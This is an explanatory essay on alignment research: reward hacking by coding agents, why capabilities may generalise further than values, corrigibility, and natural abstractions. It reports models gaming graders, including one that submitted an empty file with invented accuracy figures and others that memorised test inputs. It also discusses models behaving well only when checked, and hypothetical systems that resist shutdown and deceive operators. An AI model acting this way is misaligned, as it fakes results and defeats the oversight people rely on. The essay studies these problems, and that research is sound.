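The reviewer's evidence becomes weaker as the model gets better at spotting checks. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model behaves well only when someone is checking. The reviewer checks 1,000 jobs and finds no problems. If such a model had a 1 per cent chance of missing each check and cutting corners, its chance of a clean record would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The company could then lower its estimate from 10 per cent to about one in 200,000. But if the model always recognises a check, it is as certain to have a clean record as an honest model, so the estimate stays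 at 10 per cent however many jobs she checks.

Yudkowsky compares this to a deal in which a stranger will either give you a billion dollars on Wednesday or steal ten billion. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't show which he will do, because a con man would hand them over too. The philosopher John Danaher objects that by this reasoning no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. The reply on Arbital is that the problem affects only evidence from short-term outward behaviour, and that developers could still learn something by recording a system's thoughts before it can hide them.

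In 72 per cent of the episodes in Thaman's experiments where a model exploited a loophole, it explicitly justified doing so in its written reasoning. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the checking program, noticed that the checker never loaded the trained classifier, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures. It justified this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available, so anyone who read its reasoning would have caught the exploit.

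### Do more capable models hack their rewards more?

Most recent studies find that stronger models exploit loopholes less often than weaker ones on the same tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports this pattern among Anthropic's reasoning models on programming problems, although OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous problems. The study used a fixed set of problems, so its results don't rule out that stronger models now exploit loopholes on harder problems instead.

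Thaman tested 13 models from four companies and found some evidence that good behaviour doesn't always carry over to harder tasks. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. He suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. The rate of cheating ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training clearly mattered, because DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated at a rate of only 0.6 per cent. But the two models' post-training also differs in other ways, and each attempted only 40 standalone tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

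*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the payroll system. Coding agents had to write 30 large programs, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. They could see tests of each feature on its own, but hidden tests combined the features as a user would. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest had a gap between its visible and hidden scores. Each tenfold increase in program size added about 27 percentage points to the gap in the worst tenth of runs, and more rounds of revision didn't reliably close it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

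Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. An agent that honestly tries to connect two features and fails will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Either way, the company sees a clean test report for software that doesn't work, but an honest failure is weak evidence about the agent's values.

Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to cheat did so less on difficult programming problems than on easy ones, probably because cheating was harder there too. On the difficult set, cheating accounted for at most 14 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. These studies suggest that a model is most likely to cheat when the honest solution is hard for it and the exploit is easy. A stronger model can solve more tasks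 honestly, so it looks better on any fixed test. But the company will also give it longer jobs, and its good record on short patches doesn't show what it will do when a payroll system is too hard for it.

### Can developers catch failures as capability rises?

The main objection to this argument is that capability rises in small steps, so developers can find and fix each failure while it is still minor, before the next step. Jan Leike of Anthropic told Transformer that safeguards can develop incrementally along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further, saying alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because training one takes enormous capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth.

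Thaman's results support the objection. Once somebody had found the loopholes, simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 88 per cent without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

However, finding them may become harder. Zhao and colleagues could measure the gap because they had written hidden tests, and Gao and colleagues could see where the true score peaked because they had a gold model. The reviewer has neither for software she can't understand. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't know in advance where a proxy will break down, so there should be a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They think serious failure is plausibly the default, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. This is a judgement about real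 systems that the theorems of Kwa and colleagues don't settle.

Small steps in capability can also produce large changes in behaviour, as they did in the traffic simulation. A fix may also block only one form of a problem. In Arbital's story, the programmers stopped the tickling but left the AI's underlying goal in place, so a smarter version found another way to pursue it. Similarly, if the company deletes the file of answers, a model whose goal is still to pass the visible tests may look for a weakness in the test program instead.

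The time available for fixes is uncertain too. The essay *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, while connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times as much computing power. This difference supports the claim that human ability isn't a natural stopping point, but doesn't show how quickly AI will pass it.

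Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that the range of things a system could do, including hiding its actions, "expands radically after that threshold". By fixing many failures below that threshold, a developer learns a lot about failures that people can see and undo. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on failures above the threshold also being visible and reversible.

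## Do capabilities carry over to new situations more reliably than values?

A model can start behaving badly as it becomes more capable even if its values never change, because it has more options. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes a stronger claim. He expects that some AI system will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its greatest feats, but predicts that its good behaviour won't carry over in the same way. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

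Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives their operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes competent far outside its training. It still avoids the reasoning errors it learned to avoid, such as convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. But it no longer accepts being shut down, and it deceives its operators when that is useful.

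He attributes the difference to what training tasks have in common. Games, proofs and business plans all reward accurate beliefs and good planning, so training on almost any such task pushes a system towards the same general skills. But a good planner can pursue almost any goal, and there is no similar push towards the goal its developers want. Competence can also undo what training achieved. Most goals are hard for a system to achieve once it has been switched off, so a capable planner has some reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

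### How far and how fast

The term "sharp left turn" combines a claim about how far capabilities generalise with a claim about how fast they improve. Soares believes both, but either could be true without the other. Suppose the software company's model becomes slightly more capable every month for five years, and each month its values suit slightly fewer of the situations it can get into. The gap between its capabilities and its values grows without any sudden jump. A sudden jump in capability would be much less dangerous if the model's values carried over. Speed mainly affects how many chances developers get to notice a problem and fix it.

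Soares also says he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself. Humans became far more capable than other animals without redesigning their own brains. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

The review *Sharp Left Turn* describes how values might get lost during training. A network may begin as a loose collection of habits that together produce good behaviour. Training may then replace these habits with a single coherent planner if the planner performs better. The planner stores its goal differently, so the good behaviour of the old habits doesn't determine what it will pursue. The review presents this as an intuition and reports no experiment. But training would penalise a new goal that led to visibly bad behaviour, so the planner's goal could differ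 from the intended one only if it did no worse on the cases the supervisor judges, as the copying rule would.

Soares's claim is hard to test in advance. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Results from current models are only indirect evidence. For example, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of training one model on "aligned" documents faded as the tests became less like the training data, but that model hadn't made a sharp left turn. The case for the claim therefore depends largely on whether there is a good reason to expect capabilities and values to generalise differently.

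### Why training teaches competence more reliably

One reason is that training can go wrong in many ways and still make a model more competent. Suppose a developer means to train a model on weather records but accidentally loads the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will still learn a great deal. A badly designed video game can still teach planning, and even learning to fool its grader may make a model more capable. General competence helps with so many tasks that developers can build it without choosing the training tasks very precisely.

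Values leave less room for error than capabilities do. Suppose a model with something like human concern for others is trained on ten million calculus problems. It might spend some of its reasoning on whether calculus is the best use of its time, or on what its supervisors think of it. A model that cares only about getting the right answers would spend that reasoning on the problems and score slightly higher. Training would favour the second model, although nobody intended to discourage concern for others. The supervisor may also fail to recognise good values, because a well-meaning model might be less agreeable than she expects.

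This argument is weaker if good values reduce a model's performance in training only slightly or not at all. A model that cares about people could still recognize that the calculus is harmless and that somebody has asked for it, and so solve the problems as efficiently as a model without those values. But the argument doesn't require a large difference in performance, because reinforcement learning can amplify a small advantage over many updates. Longer and more open-ended training tasks also make it harder for developers to predict which values will score best.

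### Faulty beliefs and faulty values

The other reason is that a model can correct mistakes in its capabilities after training. Suppose a model has learned to calculate logarithms but has also picked up a false rule of thumb that the answers almost always start with 2. It uses a wrong logarithm in a simulation of a suspension bridge and gets absurd results. The model traces the error to the logarithm and recalculates it. It can stop relying on the rule without being trained to do so, because it is trying to produce a working simulation and can detect that this one has failed.

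Suppose training was meant to teach kindness, but the raters also rewarded flattery. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem kind and also to make people dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but that desire doesn't make any simulation fail. Whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on its other desires, and it might decide to stop flattering people or to stop being kind.

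In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky similarly says that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but not at goals that match the intended ones only on the training cases. Human behaviour is a rough parallel. Adrenaline helps people escape from tigers but can ruin a maths exam, so people learn to calm themselves. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, but few people see their enjoyment of sex as a fault to fix.

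Simple arithmetic shows why this asymmetry could matter even if progress is slow. Suppose a model keeps meeting new situations, and each one adds a random shock with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to its errors. The model corrects a fifth of its existing error in beliefs each time, but none of its error in values:

next belief error = 0.8 × current belief error + shock

next value error = current value error + shock

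The typical belief error settles at about 1.7 no matter how many situations follow, while the typical value error reaches 10 after a hundred situations and 100 after ten thousand. Real values may not drift like this, since an agent that cares about its goals has a reason to protect them. But protecting them would also preserve any error they began with.

A supervisor can supply the missing correction. If each correction removes a fifth of the difference between the model's values and her verdicts, the model's value error stops growing, but it settles around her error instead of zero. For example, if she wrongly approves unchecked uses of the date function, her corrections keep pulling the model back towards approving them.

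The contrast between capabilities and values is less clear in fields where mistakes don't have obvious consequences. Byrnes points out that moral philosophy, macroeconomics and military strategy have no perfect external judge, so a model's competence in them might be as unreliable as its values. But he argues that people can make progress without such a judge by noticing whether ideas make sense and fit together, as mathematicians did for centuries before computers could check their proofs. A thoughtful agent might also notice when its values conflict, but consistency alone doesn't settle which value to give up.

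### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from a remark in a paper on RLHF that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. He thinks this is true more broadly, because judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. For example, most people can recognise a good government, but few could create one. Children also know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it for themselves.

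He also points out that developers often build reward models by adding a small, simple component to a large language model, which suggests that the language model already represents most of what is needed to judge an output. Its training text contains an enormous amount of discussion of what people value. A model that is unsure whether something is good can also assume the thing is bad and avoid it. This caution works less well for capabilities, because an agent that avoids everything uncertain won't achieve much.

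Byrnes points out that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Similarly, the reviewer can't write a payroll system, but she knows that employees shouldn't be able to look up each other's salaries. If the model learns that preference from her and understands what its own code does, it can apply the preference to code she could never read. So a weak supervisor may be able to teach values that apply well beyond her own abilities.

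However, a model can know what she would want without acting on it. Soares argues by analogy that although chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, this doesn't make an enhanced chimp more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands evolution. Similarly, the small size of reward models suggests that a judgement is easy to extract from a language model, but it doesn't show whether the extracted judgement follows the intended rule or the copying rule.

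The claim that checking is easier than doing is also less certain when the supervisor is weak. A formal proof is much easier to check than to find, but a hundred thousand lines of code can contain a fault that takes longer to find than the code took to write. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit. He also warns that a powerful model may find flaws in a much weaker reward model if training lets it optimise directly against that reward model. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect capable models to understand human values, but a weaker reason to expect training to make them act on those values.

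### What can human evolution show?

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes, including through relatives. It produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and in their environment these drives helped them pass on their genes. Humans can now understand genetic fitness, but they haven't adopted it as their goal. As they became capable enough to reach the Moon, their behaviour moved further from what selection had favoured.

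Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

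On this account, humans advanced so abruptly because almost all of what brains learned had previously been wasted. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of running millions of separate learners for billions of steps and then deleting them. Pope therefore sees no comparable supply of wasted learning for an AI to start using. He still thinks AI could advance quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by seeking out and refining its own training data. He considers the second route riskier, because repeated training on a model's own outputs could gradually move its values away from human ones.

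Pope also denies that evolution shows trained values failing in a new environment. Modern people grow up in the modern world and their brains learn from its rewards throughout their lives, rather than arriving with values already formed in the ancient one. He therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs. Comparing them shows that the same learning system develops differently in different surroundings, which is much less surprising.

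For AI itself, he compares eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, with eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better ways to divide computing power between model size and data. He expects ordinary engineering to fix most conflicts between the techniques and the advances, and proposes testing this by applying an advance and checking whether the alignment technique still works. The experiment is sensible, but his examples are mostly improvements to the training process, so they provide little evidence about a model that makes discoveries and gains options its developers never considered.

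Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and proposes a different one. He imagines a minor god called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to pass on their genes, so she gives them drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa until it works, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception and drugs that suppress appetite. People still have all the drives she gave them, but they satisfy or suppress them in ways she didn't foresee.

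Some writers think Ev should be fairly satisfied, since there are billions of people and most still want children. Byrnes replies that this depends on what she wanted, which the story leaves open. The story is only a partial answer to Pope, because each modern child still learns from scratch. It applies best to an AI that keeps learning after its release, in surroundings that its own discoveries have changed. A developer who fixed the reward function in advance and then stopped watching would be in much the same position as Ev.

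### Learning without supervision

Byrnes's account of open-ended learning helps explain why the two sides disagree. He breaks it into three parts: producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month can do all three, and will come out knowing more mathematics without any new data from outside. An AI that could do this in every field would keep giving itself new options and ways of thinking, and so would itself create a distribution gap that kept growing.

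In 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models couldn't do all of this to any significant degree. The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026 suggests that models have since become much better at producing and selecting ideas, at least where a program can check the proofs. That work isn't evidence that a model can keep building on its own discoveries for years without people involved.

Millidge and Pope are most persuasive when people continue to supervise the system. If the payroll model discovers a new way to use salary records, it can describe the idea to the reviewer, and she can tell it whether she approves. Soares is more persuasive when a system makes a thousand such discoveries by itself, each building on the last, and nobody judges what it does with them. Whether values or capabilities generalise further may therefore depend on how much the system learns on its own and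 how long people continue to correct it.

Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism. People might stay involved in every step, as they mostly do with current models, but he expects developers to build systems that can work without them. An AI might also remain obedient while it learns, applying its creativity only to the problem it was given. He considers this an open question, because the same ability to rethink a protein problem might lead an AI to rethink what it wants. Developers also have tools that Ev lacked, such as ways to examine a model's internal workings and perhaps to set its goals more directly. He still leans towards pessimism but says he is unsure.

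### Would a model that wants correction repair its own values?

Continued correction by a weak supervisor also passes on the supervisor's mistakes. A model might escape this problem if it wanted people to correct it. Such a model, which researchers call corrigible, lets its overseers change it or shut it down and helps them find its faults. Paul Christiano argues that developers don't have to make a model perfectly corrigible, because a roughly corrigible one will help them improve it.

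*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano as saying that an agent generally prefers to build successors that share its preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will probably pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent, however, knows that its overseer would want a more accurate version, even if it doesn't yet know what that version is, so it has a reason to reduce the distortion. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a broad basin of attraction. He compares developing such systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep doesn't lead to a fall.

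In the reviewer's case, a corrigible model might notice that she keeps approving unchecked uses of the date function and tell her that the function sometimes returns an empty value. She would then change her verdicts. Unlike ordinary supervision, this uses the model's greater knowledge to reduce her error as well as its own. If this worked reliably, a strong model could end up with better values than its weak supervisor's labels would have taught it.

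But the model also has to learn the wish for correction, and the reviewer may teach it imperfectly. Suppose the model wants her to feel in control, instead of wanting her to understand and correct its mistakes. It will accept every correction she offers and report the small faults she likes to hear about, but it has no reason to mention the date function if this would only make her doubt its earlier work. It behaves like a model that does want its mistakes corrected until she needs information she wouldn't welcome. Nothing outside the model fixes this error either, so the basin exists only if the wish for correction starts out accurate enough.

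Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that testing can establish whether an AI's values will carry over to new situations. He compares AI developers to engineers building a new kind of cargo ship that they can test only on a lake. The engineers can easily fix leaks and drag, but to make the ship survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they have to predict stresses that the lake never produces, which requires a theory of how materials behave. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change after it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself, and testing can't guide them further once they have fixed every fault they can see.

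The AI could help by looking for faults in itself. Gillen replies that it will often have to guess too, because it may not notice a desire until it has the means to satisfy it. People can be surprised by what they want once they have money or power. He also considers making the change slowly and testing at every stage, but a capable system may recognise the tests, and training it on each failure may teach it to pass them without removing the cause of the failures.

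Gillen concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail. He reached that estimate by imagining faults that every available test would miss and judging how plausible each one was. He acknowledges that this method can exaggerate the danger, because a creative person can always think of more faults. The ship comparison shows why passing tests isn't enough, but not how many serious faults would remain in a real system.

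Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal, such as curing cancer, gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Developers would still have to teach corrigibility accurately. According to an 80,000 Hours interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed his proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs.

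## Can a simplified account of a weak agent's intent survive a change of concepts?

Even a model whose only goal is to carry out the reviewer's intent has to work from her description of it, which is in her own terms. Suppose she has told the model that payroll reports must not reveal what anyone earns. She sorts reports into two kinds, those that list individual salaries, which are unacceptable, and those that give only averages, which are fine. This works for years because the averages cover whole departments, each with at least twenty people. Then the model builds a tool that calculates the average for any group a user chooses. Somebody asks for the average salary of accountants in the Leeds office. There is only one, so the average reveals what that person earns, even though the reviewer's description classes the report as fine.

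By her description, the resulting report is fine. It also reveals exactly what the accountant earns.

### What a simplified description leaves out

*Natural Abstractions* (2023) describes an abstraction as a function that throws away most of the information about a detailed system and keeps what matters for certain predictions. For example, an engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only the voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit. Sometimes the discarded detail turns out to matter, and the abstraction is said to leak.

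The reviewer's two kinds of report are also an abstraction, although she uses them to judge reports rather than to predict anything. Let S be the set of detailed states that the model can tell apart, which here means every possible report together with the data behind it. Let C be the set of her categories. A function f assigns each state to a category, and a function u gives each category a value, so the model can rank states by

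u(f(s))

This is a lossy abstraction, because f treats many different states as the same and discards whatever distinguishes them. Now let V(s) be how good she would judge a state to be if she understood everything about it. If u gives the right value to each category, the model can rely on her description in a new situation under two conditions:

- **Every new state has a category.** In other words, f extends to the new states.
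- **States in the same category are equally good.** If f(s) = f(t), then V(s) = V(t).

The accountant's case breaks the equal-value condition. A report can also fall outside her categories. Suppose the model publishes a formula that predicts salary from job title, age and postcode. The formula contains no salaries and no averages, but a colleague could use it to work out somebody's pay to within a few pounds. The accountant has never thought about such a formula, so f doesn't place it in any of her categories.

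### The same categories can become a worse guide

States in the same category are almost never exactly equal in value, so it helps to measure how much of the variation in value the categories capture. The law of total variance splits this variation into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | C]) + E[Var(V | C)]

The first term on the right measures how much the average value differs between categories. The second measures how much value varies within a category, which her description misses.

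Suppose her two categories are equally common, and the reports in them have average values of +3 and −3. The variance between categories is then 9. Among familiar reports, the variance inside each category is 1, because the sets of departmental averages are similar. Among the reports the stronger model can create, the category averages stay the same, but the variance inside each category rises to 13.5. These numbers are invented, and the last row of the table assumes that values inside a category follow a bell curve.

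| | Familiar reports | Reports the stronger model can create |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between categories | 9 | 9 |
| Variance inside categories | 1 | 13.5 |
| Total variance | 10 | 22.5 |
| Share that her categories explain | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that an "acceptable" report has a value below zero | about 1 in 740 | about 1 in 5 |

Only the range of options has changed. Her intent, her categories and the values she gives them are the same. The 90 per cent figure measures how well her categories suit one set of reports, so it can't show how well they suit another.

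The last row also assumes that the model picks an acceptable report at random. If the model optimizes only u(f(s)), all acceptable reports score equally, so something else, such as speed, will determine which one it picks. If the fastest reports skip a check on the size of the group, the results will be worse than those in the table.

More capability can also make her categories a better guide. If most of the variation among the old reports came from arithmetic mistakes, and the stronger model doesn't make any, the variance within each category falls. She can also improve the categories, for example by separating averages over at least ten people from averages over fewer, but first somebody has to notice that group size matters. The model can list thousands of differences between two reports, including the font, but it can't tell from her description which ones she would care about.

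### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

An agent can also replace its whole ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer has a clear meaning, and it can't plan until it finds one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

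De Blanc rejects giving an agent a goal that refers only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal. Such a goal could avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's theories change. But the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the new ontology into the old one. Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives a value to each state in the old ontology, O₀. If a function φ translates each state of the new ontology, O₁, into the old one, the agent can value a new state s by U(φ(s)). This has the same form as u(f(s)), but the agent has to work out the translation itself. He lets φ give probabilities, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

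To find φ, he also uses a translation in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not be an exact inverse. The agent takes a state in the new ontology, translates it into the old one, predicts there what some action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly:

φ⁻¹ ∘ T₀ ∘ φ ≈ T₁

T₀ and T₁ are the old and new predictions of what the action does. The same should hold in reverse, and both ontologies should predict the same observations after translation. A search program looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total error.

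De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the five-place corridor with the same end of the four-place one, and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old inner places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

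This result depends on the agent's goal being easy to recognise. If its goal had been the third of the four places, the same translation would give full value to the fourth of the five places and about half value to the middle one, which may not be what its designer wanted. The procedure matches states only by how they behave and what the agent observes in them, not by why anyone cared about them. A report on one left-handed accountant behaves like any other average and looks the same on the screen, so this kind of matching would probably count it as an average.

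De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. His main aim was to get others to work on the problem.

### What do people's values refer to?

De Blanc's agent starts with an explicit goal, but a model that learns from people has to discover what their goals refer to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is the main conceptual difficulty. People mostly value things they infer, which statisticians call latent variables, such as whether a friend is happy, rather than the light and sound that reach their senses. They also care about the real thing and not their estimate of it, so they want the friend to be happy, not just to look happy.

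But a latent variable is part of somebody's model of the world and may not correspond to anything in the world itself. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy, and persuading the person that the ghosts are happy isn't what the person wanted.

Asking people doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. One world contains a genocide in a country that few reporters visit. People will rate that world lower only if the pictures include evidence of the killing, so the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could instead ask them to rank its actions, but they can't predict everything an action will do, and some actions involve things missing from their model of the world. A premodern thinker, for example,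 couldn't have judged genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because people can care about strangers their choices will never affect.

The AI will make people's mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but the things they value may not appear in its own, better model.

Ghosts are an extreme case, and most people who stop believing in them still look after their families. A slightly wrong concept that guides many decisions is a more serious problem. For example, the reviewer thinks that data either is anonymous or isn't. The model knows that anonymity depends on how many people fit the description and what the reader already knows about them. No property in the model's account exactly matches the one she has in mind, but the model would be badly mistaken to conclude that she doesn't care about anything.

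### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth thinks some human concepts refer to something outside the mind. The concept of a tree, for example, refers to a pattern found all over the Earth. An alien or an AI with a completely different model of the world could notice the pattern too, because examining one tree helps it predict what others will be like.

The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea with the claim that the world allows good short summaries and that many different minds will learn roughly the same ones. Erik and colleagues, who reviewed Wentworth's work on the subject, explain it with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair on the cat moves, because noise quickly wipes out any effect the hairs might have on the mouse. Any other animal in the area would find the same summary useful, whatever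 its goals.

Erik and colleagues divide the hypothesis into several claims, some of which could be true without the others. Most minds might draw their concepts from the same small set, but each might use a different part of it, so an AI's concepts could still be unfamiliar to people. The hypothesis therefore also depends on general-purpose minds being able to learn each other's concepts. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but will learn one from a few examples. A concept too complicated for a human brain would be an exception, and such exceptions are more likely to matter when the model is much more capable than its supervisor.

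### When is a concept certain to translate?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that its concept will have a counterpart in another agent's model of the world. They assume that the two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

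- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates this with a pair of drawings. One person draws random green and purple lines, then gives a copy with only the green lines to a friend, who adds new random purple ones. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can read them off either drawing, and someone who knows them learns nothing about one set of purple lines from the other. A single green line isn't enough, because the drawings still have the other green lines in common. The whole first drawing contains too much, because nobody can reconstruct its purple lines from the second.

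Temperature is a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, studying the molecules in one portion gives you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

Suppose the reviewer's concept is natural, and the model's own concepts fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the model's concepts then determine hers. The idea is that X₁ and X₂ each reveal her concept on their own, so the model's concepts must include that shared information to fully explain the connection.

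They also prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. The model might use the whole of X₁ or the whole of X₂ as its concept, since either one explains the connection between them. She can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part alone is enough to work out her concept.

The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two results usually agree unless the coin is very close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

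The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which is its most demanding assumption when the supervisor is weak. A strong model will predict many things better than the supervisor does, and the theorem applies only to the parts of the world where their predictions agree. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of things, and where they do, the agents still have to find out which word refers to which latent.

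Even a perfect translation meets only one of the conditions for relying on her description. It lets the model assign new states to her categories, but it doesn't make the states within a category equally good. For example, the model knows exactly what she means by an average, but the accountant's salary is still disclosed.

### What would follow if the hypothesis were true or false

In the best case, human values are natural abstractions and most advanced AI systems learn them. As Erik and colleagues understand Wentworth's view, even quite crude alignment methods might then work, because developers would mainly have to direct the system towards a concept it already had. If values aren't natural abstractions but many other human concepts are, developers could still find those concepts inside a model and use them to understand what the model is doing. If the hypothesis is false, developers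 may have to work much harder to make AI systems use human concepts at all.

Work on the theory has mainly covered concepts that aren't closely related to values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely dealing with loyalty, friendship or goodness. In the comments, one reader proposes honesty as a test case. An ant trap makes ants carry poison home as if it were food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The reader worries that honesty may make sense only between agents of roughly similar ability, in which case a far more capable AI might not apply it to people. Another reader doubts that even "chair" is a natural concept, because what chairs have in common is that one person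 can sit on them.

These are remarks in a discussion, but they point to a gap in the argument. The mouse and any other animal share an interest in where the cat is going. The reviewer's concept of privacy, however, depends on what people can do with information about each other, and a model could predict the payroll data perfectly without that concept. A model that has to predict what people say and do is more likely to learn it, because people often talk about privacy.

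### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

There is a fair amount of evidence that different learners' concepts converge to some extent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers have successfully merged parts of different networks. Erik and colleagues add that the chess program AlphaZero learned concepts that human players use.

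Huh and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, the platonic representation hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger, even when some learn from text and others from images, which suggests they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for shared representations in people. Brain recordings are noisy and brains differ in anatomy, but different people's brains respond in partly the same patterns, and the study's method recovers a shared space directly from the recordings.

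*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) is more cautious about artificial networks. It concludes from earlier experiments that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge, but that the extent is unclear. It discusses possible reasons for convergence: training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations will work for many tasks than for one. If the second reason is right, models should become more alike as developers train them on more tasks.

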